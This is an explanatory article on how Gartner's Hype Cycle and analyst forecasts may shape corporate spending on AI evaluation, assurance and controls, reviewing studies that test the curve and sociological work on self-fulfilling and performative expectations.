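# How hype cycles and analyst expectations shape corporate investment in AI safety

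## What are analyst firms, hype cycles and AI safety spending?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence spend some money on finding out whether their systems behave safely, and some on limiting the damage when they don't. The amount depends on how fast managers expect the technology to spread, how badly they think it could go wrong, and what they expect regulators and customers to ask for. A small industry of analyst firms sells forecasts about such questions. The best known is Gartner, an American research and advisory company. Its best-known product is the Hype Cycle, a curve on which it plots new technologies as they pass from excitement through disappointment to ordinary use. There is little direct evidence either way on whether the Hype Cycle, or the other forecasts and rankings that Gartner and its rivals sell, changes what companies spend on AI safety.

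### Industry analysts and who pays them

Industry analysts study the market for a technology and sell their findings as advice. Prominent firms include Gartner, Forrester and IDC. A typical customer is the head of IT at a company such as an insurer, who pays for a year or more of access to reports and the analysts who write them. Before signing with a vendor, the customer can talk to an analyst or send in the vendor's proposal for review. The firms also rank vendors. Gartner's Magic Quadrant places the vendors in one market on a grid by completeness of vision and ability to execute. Forrester's Wave and IDC's MarketScape are similar.

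Gartner took in $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About $5.1 billion came from the segment that sells research and advice, nearly all by subscription. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. The company had roughly 13,300 client organisations at the end of the year, and Gartner's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) puts the average client's contracts at $388,000 a year.

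Most of this money comes from organisations that use technology, but a good deal comes from those that sell it. According to Gartner's *2024 Annual Report*, technology vendors account for a little under a quarter of the company's $5.3 billion in contract value, or roughly $1.2 billion a year. Gartner says they get market knowledge and exhibition space at its conferences, and they can also buy the right to hand out reprints of its research. Any vendor can request a briefing, a meeting in which it tells an analyst about its products, without paying. Gartner counts more than 23,000 of these briefings a year.

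Gartner denies that it treats paying vendors more kindly. It says it forbids its analysts to own shares in the companies they cover. Gartner (2025), in a note on how its experts deal with vendors, says that an analyst who advises a paying vendor may not tell it how to improve its place in a ranking. Even if every analyst follows these rules, an analyst can still pick up a market's vocabulary from the people selling into it. Gartner also tells shareholders that it advises both buyers and vendors of AI, helping buyers select tools and govern their data, and helping vendors with pricing and packaging.

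Securities analysts mostly work for banks and brokers, and they advise investors on whether a company's shares are worth buying. A Gartner analyst might instead study which software a hospital should buy. A notice in Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its Hype Cycle for AI, states that Gartner does not give investment advice. Gartner is also a listed company, so its managers have to answer securities analysts' questions. Barchart's *5 Revealing Analyst Questions From Gartner's Q4 Earnings Call* reports that Jeffrey Meuler of the investment bank Baird asked why the managers expected the value of Gartner's contracts to grow faster in 2026.

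### The Hype Cycle chart

Jackie Fenn drew the first Hype Cycle in 1995, during her first year as a Gartner analyst. She had noticed that one technology after another rose and fell in reputation in the same way, and she meant the chart as a warning to buyers. She took inspiration for the stage names from *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's seventeenth-century allegory of a hard journey. Gartner published the chart as a one-off research note, but clients kept asking Fenn at conferences when she would update it. Gartner now revises more than a hundred versions every year, each showing the technologies in one area, such as AI or government services, as dots along the same curve.

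Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe each stage of the hype cycle. In the first, which Gartner now calls the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough, a demonstration or just a press release gets people talking, usually before there is anything to buy. Press coverage grows and the first products appear, which are expensive and awkward to use. For example, a Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, many vendors enter the market, and many companies look at the technology but few act. Then early products fail in public, press coverage turns negative, and the technology enters the Trough of Disillusionment, where some vendors merge or go out of business and the survivors improve their products. On the Slope of Enlightenment, better products arrive and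 a wider range of companies work out what the technology is good for. The technology reaches mainstream use in the last stage, the Plateau of Productivity.

Linden and Fenn give rough adoption figures for the later phases. At the start of the slope, often well under 5 percent of the intended users have adopted the technology, and the plateau begins when about 30 percent have. By Gartner's own account, then, nearly all the hype comes when very few of the intended users have adopted the technology.

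The hype cycle's odd shape comes from joining two simpler curves. The left one is a bell curve of expectations, in which enthusiasm rises and falls more or less regardless of what the product can do. The right one is an S-curve of performance, a standard picture of a technology improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. The trough lies where the bell curve has almost finished falling and the S-curve has not yet started to rise steeply. Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis "visibility", while Gartner now uses it for expectations. In either version, two technologies at the same height may have had different amounts of hype, because Linden and Fenn give each technology its own scale. A networking method that only wireless companies care about can be at its peak with a fraction of the press coverage that video on demand gets.

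Gartner marks each dot with an estimate of the years left before the technology reaches the plateau: under two, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. The dot's position alone doesn't show this. For example, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, at the peak of its chart for government services and expected them to shape the public sector's use of AI within two to five years. A separate symbol marks technologies that Gartner expects to become obsolete before they reach the plateau.

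Gartner's estimate of how long a technology normally takes to move through the hype cycle has changed. In 2003 Linden and Fenn put it at five to eight years for an ordinary technology, two to four for a fast one, and a decade or two for a slow one. In 2025 Gartner wrote that three to five years is common and that some technologies drop off along the way. Linden and Fenn also described "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly cycle between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and included artificial intelligence among their examples.

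The report behind each chart also contains a priority matrix, a table that sets the same estimate of years against the expected benefit, from low to "transformational", so that managers can quickly find the technologies expected to bring large benefits soon. According to Gartner, the report's entry for each technology gives a definition, the business impact, what drives and blocks adoption, advice to users and, in most cases, examples of companies that sell the technology. Gartner reserves the full research for paying clients, but the curve alone circulates widely in sales pitches and textbooks.

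How a company should respond to a technology's position on the hype cycle depends on its appetite for risk. Gartner sorts its clients into Type A (aggressive), Type B (moderate) and Type C (conservative). Fenn has said that clients can usually name their own type immediately, though some name two because their product department is Type A and their IT department is Type C. Linden and Fenn expect a few particularly aggressive firms to run pilots before the peak. By the slope, Type A firms are fairly comfortable adopting, Type B firms are investigating and piloting, and Type C firms are still wary. Most Type B firms buy on the plateau, and Type C firms follow. Gartner gives much the same advice today without the letters. It advises companies to move early if they can accept that some bets fail, to insist on a cost-benefit analysis if they are more moderate, and otherwise to wait until others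 have shown results.

The 2003 drawing includes the slogan "Don't Join in Just Because It's 'In'" and another against missing out on a technology because it has gone out of fashion. So the same dot on the curve can lead one company to start a pilot and another to leave the subject alone for three years.

### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is money and staff time that goes to evaluation, assurance, or controls on AI risk. AI evaluation means testing what a system can do, how it fails and how it behaves. For example, a company might pay two engineers for a month to write a thousand awkward customer requests and grade how its chatbot handles them.

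AI assurance is evidence from an audit, certificate or outside test that an AI system, or the way a company manages it, meets a stated standard. For example, a company can pay for an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That audit examines the company's procedures, so a company could pass it without anyone having rigorously tested a particular AI model.

Controls prevent or limit harm while the system is running. For example, when an AI agent proposes a payment over $1,000, software can hold it until an employee approves it. The cost of this control includes the employee's time as well as the software.

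These categories overlap. A test by an outside firm is evaluation, and it is also assurance if the testers measure against a stated standard and sign a report that others can rely on. Budgets rarely separate the categories, so a headline figure for "AI governance" or "responsible AI" could be mostly audits, mostly software or mostly salaries. Without a breakdown, a reader can't tell whether an increase in the figure paid for any testing.

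AI safety spending also differs between companies that develop AI models and companies that deploy them. At a laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, it includes research on training models to behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities before release, and protection of the models against theft. A company that deploys AI usually buys access to a model that someone else trained, and it often can't see inside the model or retrain it from scratch. It can test the finished product on its own work, restrict which data and systems the product can access, and have people monitor it. Some firms, including Microsoft and Google, both develop and deploy models. A laboratory's research budget and a retailer's audit fee cover different work, so adding or comparing them is not very informative. The Hype Cycle is written for companies that deploy AI. If it affects spending at the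 laboratories, much of the effect probably comes indirectly, through their customers' and investors' expectations.

### One bank, one budget

A hypothetical bank wants AI agents to handle disputed card payments. The agents would read the customer's complaint, look up the account and issue a refund without an employee checking first. The launch is six months away, and the bank has set aside $600,000 for safety, which will pay for one of the following.

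- A governance dashboard: software that lists every agent in the bank, logs what each one does and produces a monthly summary for the board.
- An outside test: a specialist firm spends two months trying to make the agents refund the wrong people or reveal another customer's balance.
- More staff: four employees review a sample of refunds and rerun the bank's own tests whenever the laboratory changes the underlying model.

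A bank that doesn't yet know how its agents fail would probably learn most from the outside test. But the result becomes outdated when the model changes, and hiring the four employees then looks like the better use of the money. The dashboard's value depends almost entirely on whether somebody reads the logs and has the power to act on them.

Now suppose the bank's chief information officer reads Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, which cites a survey in which only 17 percent of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Elsewhere Gartner says that organisations which strengthen their control over risk, visibility and cost early will be better placed to profit from AI. A dashboard vendor may have sent her this research, since vendors can buy the right to share it.

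Her reading leads to safer agents only if several things happen in turn. First, it has to change what she believes, perhaps by convincing her that rival banks are moving or that the risk is larger than she thought. That belief then has to change the budget, which could go up or down. An aggressive bank might add $300,000 and launch on time, while a conservative one might take a place near the peak of the hype cycle as a reason to wait, and a bank with no agents needs no money for testing them. Next, the bank has to decide how to spend the money. It may lean toward buying a dashboard over hiring four people, because a dashboard has a product name and a list of vendors to compare. The bank could get this far and still end up with a dashboard that nobody opens, so the last step is testing, in which somebody runs the agents against hard cases, finds a fault, and can hold up the launch until the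 bank has fixed it.

Each of these steps is a guess until there is evidence for it. The bank might also have moved the money without any chart, after a letter from the regulator, a fraud at another bank, or a large corporate customer's demand for a certificate. Crediting the chart requires some idea of what the bank would have bought if its chief information officer had never seen it.

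## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

A chief information officer who sees AI agents near the peak of Gartner's chart learns something about their future only if most technologies rise, slump and recover roughly as the curve shows, and if Gartner has put AI agents at the right point on it. Academics, investors and journalists have occasionally tested both assumptions. Their samples are small and their methods rough, but the results mostly contradict Gartner. Only a minority of technologies seem to go through the full cycle.

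### Tests against news and search data

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the charts that Gartner published for energy companies and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's results with the number of news articles, as a measure of visibility, and the number of search requests, as a measure of users' interest. They strongly criticized the approach and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model so that its analysts could work with numbers.

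Three technologies is a tiny sample, and energy is a slow industry. Linden and Fenn say a slow technology can take a decade or two to move through the cycle, so seven years of charts would probably cover only part of tidal power's progress. The test is better evidence about where Gartner places technologies than about whether they follow the curve.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found mismatches between Gartner's reports and the data. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype but look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies age. The two papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Steinert worked on both and both rely on Gartner's own records.

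Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared more varied cases in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013): internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They found the pattern of hype varied a lot across the three. They also argued that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels, from single projects up to society at large, affect one another. But they deliberately picked technologies known for hype, so their cases can't show how often hype happens.

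News and search counts are also poor measures of expectations, which Gartner says it plots. An article about a tidal turbine's failure raises the news count as much as one about its launch. Searches can fall because people have lost interest, or because they already know where to find the product.

A good match between Gartner's placements and search data would be weak evidence that technologies follow the hype cycle, because the placements are partly based on search data. Gartner's analysts argue over where to place each technology on the curve, and one of them has described the final choice as a judgement call. They draw on conversations with clients, briefings from vendors, press coverage and Google Trends.

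Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) reviewed the academic literature in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* and found that academics are more sceptical of the hype cycle than the industry is. They list flaws in Gartner's method and in how it gathers information, and they think the curve oversimplifies, but they also see some benefits. They end by asking for a mathematical version of the model tested against data, as Steinert and Leifer did fifteen years earlier.

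There has been at least one attempt. Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, built a model for technologies that come out of basic science. They count papers and patents. The number of papers published each year on a new subject, N, rises and falls in a bell shape, much as new infections do in an epidemic. Patents, they assume, depend on all the knowledge that scientists have accumulated so far. The yearly number of patents, P, therefore follows the running total of papers, after a delay t*. The hype curve H is the sum of the two:

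$$H(t) = N(t) + P(t - t^*)$$

If the delay is long, papers decline before patents start to rise quickly, which leaves a trough in the sum. With a short delay, patents rise while papers decline, so the sum falls from its peak directly to the plateau, with no trough.

Campani and Vaglio tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in many phone screens, using 8,000 to 9,000 papers and roughly 20,000 patents. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, as the model predicts, but the delay was short and there was no trough. They report similar results for several other materials, including superconducting magnesium diboride, with delays of four to six years.

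In this model, adding together two quantities that grow at different times can produce a trough even if nobody is disappointed. The trough's depth also depends on a choice of scale. Papers and patents have no common unit, so Campani and Vaglio set the peak year for papers to 1 and the peak year for patents to 0.5, copying the proportions of Gartner's drawing. The model shows that Gartner's shape is easy to produce, but not that buyers' expectations follow it.

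### Going back through the old charts

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's yearly charts for emerging technologies to see what had become of the entries. Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became commonplace, emergent computing disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which had looked almost finished, took decades more.

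Mullany found that few technologies went through a hype cycle he could identify. He also found that Gartner had missed most of the important technologies early in their adoption. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well." A summary on a networking blog, *Worth Reading* (2020), includes two more conclusions, that many technologies just die and that others make progress when nobody is looking.

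The smartphone is the standard embarrassing counterexample to the hype cycle. The critic David Gerard points out that it appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been through a peak. One Gartner analyst says they drum the lesson "remember the smartphone" into new colleagues.

Mullany's review covers many technologies over a long time, but it depends on one person's judgement of what counted as success, failure or a recognisable cycle. It also relies on a list that Gartner had already filtered. Gartner's analysts include the technologies they think clients will care about, so the charts leave out most of the obscure failures and can leave out quiet successes too.

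Technologies also disappear from the chart, and a reviewer has to guess whether they failed, became ordinary, or came back under another name. One analyst has described a three-year limit on entries, introduced to make room for newer technologies. Gartner often expects a technology to take five or ten years to reach the plateau, so under that rule it would leave the chart long before anyone could see whether it got there. When Gartner dropped "big data", industry commentators wondered whether progress had been slower than expected. Reviewers will overstate how many technologies reach the plateau if they count only those still on the chart, and understate it if they treat every removal as a failure.

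The charts also have a bias in the other direction. Another analyst says that Gartner never moves a dot backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. Gartner does sometimes move dots back, as it did in 2024 with two entries on its AI chart, cloud AI services and edge AI (which runs on local devices instead of in a data centre). But if analysts mostly move dots forwards, the charts will show technologies advancing along the curve more or less regardless of how those technologies are actually doing.

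According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025), a 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja found that most of the 151 technologies it covered went through all five stages of Gartner's hype cycle. This finding supports the curve only if each technology's stages were determined from a source other than Gartner's own charts.

### The arithmetic for 100 technologies

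The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from early excitement through a slump to wide use, and that six in ten of those that enter the slump do not recover.

Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies complete the hype cycle, and that every technology that recovers from the trough counts as completing it. Those 20 are the four in ten that recover, so 50 technologies entered the trough (20 divided by 0.4) and 30 of them never recovered. The other 50 never entered the trough. They shouldn't all be counted as failures, because some may have spread steadily without a slump, while others may have faded before anyone got excited.

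The assumption that every recovery is a complete path may well be false. A technology could recover from a slump but reach only a niche, or it could slump and recover without having had much of a peak. Each such recovery raises the number of technologies that must have entered the trough, because recovered technologies must still make up four in ten of those that entered it.

| Recoveries that are not complete paths | Enter the trough | Recover | Do not recover | Never enter the trough |
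|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

So both estimates fit any number of slumps from 50 to 100. In the top row, half of all technologies never have the slump that Gartner's curve predicts. In the bottom row, they all do, so Gartner is right about the slump but wrong about the recovery. We can't tell from The Economist's two figures which row is closer to the truth. The chance of recovery is 40 percent in every row because that figure was an input to the calculation.

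The inputs are also uncertain. If "perhaps a fifth" were really 15 percent, about 38 technologies in the top row would have entered the trough; at 25 percent, about 63 would have. Some technologies counted as casualties may also recover later. A reviewer who stopped counting ten years after the 1995 chart might have counted speech recognition as a casualty. If 5 of the 30 casualties in the top row recovered later, the recovery rate would rise from 40 to 50 percent. Recent technologies have had the least time to recover, so estimates of this kind probably understate the recovery rate.

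### Generative AI in the trough

Generative AI is the most prominent recent test of the hype cycle. Gartner's 2024 chart of emerging technologies already showed it past the peak and declining, according to a Computerworld report reposted by beSpacific as *Generative AI is sliding into the 'trough of disillusionment'*. Gartner put it in the trough in 2025. The speaker in Gartner's talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says AI technologies are moving through the cycle unusually fast, partly because so much money has gone into them.

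Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, asked whether public data show people losing faith in generative AI. They reasoned that a loss of faith would reduce funding, use and attention, so they looked at venture capital, startup creation, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage worldwide.

*Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, describes the result as growing momentum. Venture investment in generative AI rose while venture funding as a whole slowed, and the number of private AI companies worth more than $1 billion increased. Media attention fluctuated. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, then rose again as companies released better models. Mora-López and colleagues suspect that university holidays caused the dip. That is plausible, since students were heavy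 users, but it would be more convincing if the same dip appeared in later summers.

Mora-López and colleagues call their work exploratory. They suggest that generative AI might skip part of the curve because companies offered it free to individuals from the start, while vendors of most technologies on Gartner's charts have to persuade corporate buyers first.

The study tests a recent placement, so it matters when its data end. Esade's account of the study dates only one movement, the 2023 dip, and gives no end date for the series. Esade's remarks on venture funding in 2025 and 2026 cite reports from PitchBook, a financial data company, and appear to be its own addition. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that generative AI did not collapse after its first burst of publicity, but much weaker evidence about what happened after Gartner's 2025 chart.

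It is also unclear what would count as a trough. Gartner now describes it as the stage when excitement wears off and early adopters report performance problems and low returns. That description doesn't include a fall in investment. A company that buys 5,000 chatbot licences adds to both spending and use that year, even if it finds that the licences save hardly anyone any time. Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* refers to "continued, steady investment in and adoption of AI", and Gartner (2026) reports both strong AI investment and uneven results, along with worries about reliability and return on investment.

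The evidence from Mora-López and colleagues counts against a trough if "trough" means that generative AI was in decline, but not if it means that many corporate buyers were disappointed with their returns, which their indicators don't measure. Venture capital probably comes closest to measuring expectations, because investors pay for what they think will happen. But those are investors' expectations, not corporate buyers', and investment is also high at a peak. Investment would rise if generative AI had skipped the trough, but also if Gartner had announced the trough too early.

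Gartner's description of the trough has become easier to meet. In the 2003 account by Linden and Fenn, the trough includes vendors merging and going out of business, which an outsider can check. Under the current description, a technology qualifies if enough early adopters complain. Most new technologies would meet that test at some point, including ones that are spreading quickly.

Contrary to Mora-López and colleagues, Truong finds the whole hype cycle in generative AI's early history. He collected tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, Bing AI or Microsoft's Office Copilot and scored their tone with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The average score rose to about 0.37 around day 30 after ChatGPT's release, fell to about 0.24 a month later, and settled near 0.27 in the third month. Truong treats these as the peak, the trough and the recovery.

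The sentiment data cover only the first 100 days, which ended in March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. A separate analysis of 28 emotions in the tweets lists some that peaked in a fifth month, which would extend the data to about April 2023. Either way, the data stop two years before Gartner's 2025 placement and can't confirm it. If Truong is right, generative AI had already passed through its trough by early 2023, and Gartner's placement was very late.

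His conclusion is doubtful. The drop from peak to trough is 0.13 on a scale that runs from −1 to +1, and the average stays positive throughout. Day 30 was 30 December, and VADER works largely by scoring words, so some of the peak could come from people wishing each other a happy new year. Almost any noisy series, including 100 days of tweets, will have a high point, a low point and something in between.

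A bigger problem with the paper is that Truong infers adoption from the order in which emotions peak instead of measuring it. He assigns each emotion to a stage of the Kübler-Ross curve, a model of how people come to terms with loss, and puts both relief and disgust under "denial". Showing adoption would require records of who used the tools and for what.

Whether generative AI follows the hype cycle also depends on which products are counted. VentureBeat's *Similarweb's new AI usage report reveals 5 surprising findings* reports that web traffic to AI writing tools fell 11 percent overall, while traffic to coding tools grew very quickly. Among the writing tools, Jasper's traffic fell 19 percent and Wordtune's fell 35 percent. Someone who studied only writing tools would find a convincing trough. VentureBeat suggests that people may not need a separate writing tool when an ordinary chatbot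 can do the job. If so, the fall reflects users moving from one generative AI product to another.

Gartner's labels have the same problem. Gartner plots generative AI and AI agents separately, although most agents run on the same language models as chatbots. In 2025 it placed generative AI in the trough, while agents were at the peak of its chart for government services. If a bank cancels a chatbot project and spends the money on an agent built on the same model, generative AI appears to lose a customer and agents appear to gain one, even though the bank is still using the same underlying technology. Renaming like this can produce a slump under one label and a boom under the next, and a study that follows a single label will record either as real.

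### The defence that the chart is a warning

Gartner can reply that critics are testing a claim it never made. Linden and Fenn present the curve as a typical progression, and one of Gartner's analysts says the chart's main purpose is to remind people that early investments carry significant risks. That warning can be useful even if the slump often doesn't happen. A buyer who has seen the curve may ask a vendor for proof before signing, which could save money either way.

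The Economist's figures support this defence fairly well for the left half of the curve but poorly for the right half. At least half of the technologies enter a trough, and six in ten of those stay there, so a buyer has good reason to be careful with something everyone is excited about. But the Slope of Enlightenment and the Plateau of Productivity reassure a buyer that productive use follows disappointment, which isn't true of most technologies that enter the trough.

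It also doesn't cover the estimates of how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau. Those are forecasts that Gartner sells to people deciding when to invest, and they should be judged by whether they come true.

Gartner allows that a technology may move fast or slowly, go through the cycle several times, or become obsolete before the plateau, and each exception makes the curve harder to disprove. In MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI?*, an interview about Gartner's AI chart, the interviewee says that the fall into the trough generally happens when expectations are not managed, and that companies are less likely to fall in if they start with targeted uses, good measures of success and good governance. This is sensible advice, but it treats the trough as something that happens to a badly run project, while the chart shows a single dot for an entire market. It also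 means that when a technology doesn't slump, its buyers can be credited with managing their expectations, so the result doesn't count against the curve.

Gartner does make some predictions that can be tested. It expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls, and a good survey could check this in 2028. Placing a technology near the peak of the hype cycle is harder to test. The only timing given is a range of years until the technology reaches the plateau, and the technology may disappear from the chart before then.

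### What a buyer can infer from a placement

For the bank that wants AI agents to handle disputed payments, a dot near the peak on Gartner's chart is mild evidence that people are promising more than the products have delivered, because it reflects the shared opinion of analysts who talk to a lot of buyers and vendors. It should make the bank more suspicious of a sales pitch, but it shouldn't persuade the bank that agents will slump next year or that the products will be dependable in three years.

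A dot in the trough suggests that other buyers have had problems, and it would help the bank to find out what they were. If their agents failed because they couldn't read scanned letters, and the bank's customers all write through an app, the trough may not matter much to the bank. A 40 percent chance of recovery is a better starting estimate than assuming that recovery is automatic, but it comes from a rough count of very different technologies. The bank would learn far more by running its own agents on old disputes for a month.

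The placement is even less useful for deciding how much to spend on safety. A technology can disappoint its buyers while more people use it every month. If the bank cut its testing budget because generative AI had entered the trough, it could be cutting just as its employees gave the tools more customer data and more decisions. The number of refunds the agents will issue and the cost of a wrong one are better guides to how much testing the bank needs.

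## How can an expectation change what companies do?

A forecast can be wrong about a technology and still change what companies spend if enough of them believe it. Their belief can even make it come true. If banks hear that most of their rivals will soon pay for outside tests of their AI agents, some will start paying so that they don't fall behind, and the forecast will seem better founded than it was. Sociologists have studied effects like this since the 1940s, mainly in banks, schools and financial markets. Their work explains how a forecast could change an AI safety budget, but it isn't about those budgets, and it gives good reasons not to assume that a forecast has changed one.

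### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the sight of the queue convinces others that the rumour is true. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails. Merton says such a prophecy produces a "reign of error", because the people who spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof that they were right from the start. Predictions about nature don't have this effect, so an astronomer's prediction doesn't change the orbit of Halley's comet.

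It is hard to tell a belief that changed the outcome from one that was simply correct. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) suggests asking what would have happened if the belief had been different. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and gives her harder work, and the pupil does well. The teacher's belief changed the outcome only if the pupil would have done worse under a teacher who thought her mediocre.

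Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief was true all along. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, but they know that, so he doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A broader term is "performative expectation", a statement about the future that changes what people do and so helps to bring about, or prevent, what it describes. The term covers cases where a company buys safety software because it expects its rivals to, and knows that this is why.

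Biggs gives several reasons why people act on a belief before they have evidence for it, and they apply quite well to companies. The person who states the belief may have authority, as an analyst does with a client who pays for advice. One kind of mistake may also do much more harm than the other. A depositor loses only an afternoon if she withdraws her savings needlessly, but she loses all of them if she leaves them in a bank that fails. Similarly, a bank's managers may worry much less about spending $50,000 on a dashboard they don't need than about being the only large bank without one when the regulator calls. Finally, somebody may profit from the belief, such as the company selling the dashboard.

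These effects exist, but they are often smaller than the famous stories suggest. In the experiments that Biggs reviews, researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers at the start of the school year that these pupils had unusual potential. By the end of the year, 63 percent of them scored above the median of the other pupils, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. Outside experiments, teachers' expectations are usually accurate. Runs on American banks did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, which Biggs gives as the setting for Merton's story. The banks that failed in that panic were mostly in worse shape beforehand than those that survived, so many of the worried depositors were probably right.

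### How a promise becomes a requirement

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argues that promises about technology turn into requirements. The usual example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that microchips would keep growing more complex at a geometric rate. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) recounts that chip makers believed him and kept paying for research into smaller components, and the prediction came true. Van Lente stresses that a prophecy has no power of its own. People acted on this one, which gave others reasons to do the same.

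A company can ignore such a promise early on. But once its customers and suppliers plan their own products around the promised date, missing that date leaves the company with a chip that nobody wants. Its engineers can then ask for money to meet the target without arguing that the target makes sense.

The same could happen with AI safety. Suppose a conference speaker promises that serious companies will soon have outsiders test their AI agents. A large customer then adds a question about outside tests to its supplier form, and a supplier that answers "no" loses a contract. After that, suppliers need the test to win the customer's business, whatever their managers thought of the speech. But the customer asked only whether a test was done, so a short, easy one may be enough.

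Pollock and Williams dislike the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" because it suggests that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it. Moore's law also depended on engineers finding ways to make components smaller, and belief could not have sustained it if they had run out of ways in 1975.

Making promises is also a business. Pollock and Williams call firms like Gartner "promissory organisations", meaning intermediaries that routinely produce claims about the future. Such firms also check other people's claims, especially those of vendors. From several years of observing Gartner, Pollock and Williams concluded that it has to defend some of its claims much more than others:

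| What Gartner produces | How it answers for it | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, such as what counts as customer relationship software | Analysts build them slowly and rarely back down when vendors challenge them | Strong and lasting, partly because buyers stop noticing them |
| Rankings, such as the Magic Quadrant | Colleagues review them before publication, and vendors who rank badly complain | Strong but contested |
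| Speculative forecasts | Hardly at all | Usually short-lived |

Pollock and Williams saw a Gartner analyst review his own old forecasts in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had happened, and very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked who had courses that were partly online. He then moved on to a prediction about a virtual university, which made the audience laugh. Pollock and Williams suggest that such failed forecasts do little harm to an analyst firm's reputation.

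Brown and Michael (2003) write in *A Sociology of Expectations* that failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged professions and whole industries. Their main example is clinical biotechnology, where companies promise treatments they must deliver themselves. The Gartner analyst had only predicted what universities would do, so it's not surprising that he faced little backlash. Still, one good-humoured talk is weak evidence, because anyone who had stopped trusting Gartner's forecasts was less likely to attend.

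If Pollock and Williams are right, an analyst risks little by publishing a bold forecast about AI risk, so its boldness isn't a reliable sign of confidence. Their table of influence also suggests that a new category of safety product could affect budgets for longer than any single forecast would.

### Models that change their markets

The most detailed evidence that a theory can change what it describes comes from finance. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, uses "performative" to mean that economics does things as well as describing them. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, sets out the several degrees of performativity that MacKenzie distinguishes. People may use a theory without effect, or their use of it may change what happens. That change can make the world more like the theory, which MacKenzie calls "Barnesian" performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, or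 less like it, which he calls "counterperformativity".

Gartner's Hype Cycle could have any of these effects. A chief information officer who pastes the curve into a presentation has used it, even if her bank would have made the same decisions anyway. If the bank postpones a purchase because of the curve, the curve has made a difference. If many banks avoid technologies in the trough and sales fall as a result, the market has become more like the curve. But the curve could also make buyers so careful at the peak that few are disappointed later, and the market would then follow it less closely. The Economist estimates that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, which suggests that Gartner seldom has enough influence to push a whole market along its curve.

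MacKenzie's best example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model of option prices, published in 1973. (Merton here is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a certain date. The model calculates what an option should cost, based partly on the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. Traders can also run the calculation backwards to find the volatility implied by an option's market price. A share has only one volatility, so if the model is right, a graph of implied volatility against the options' fixed prices should be a flat line.

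In 1985 the economist Mark Rubinstein tested the model by checking for that flat line. But traders had already been looking for departures from it to make money. Fischer Black, one of the model's inventors, sold them sheets of calculated option values to use on the trading floor. Traders sold options that looked too expensive and bought ones that looked too cheap, which pushed prices toward the line. MacKenzie therefore thinks the model may have passed the test partly because traders were using it. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) says the model succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and traders used it, not because it described a pattern that already existed in prices.

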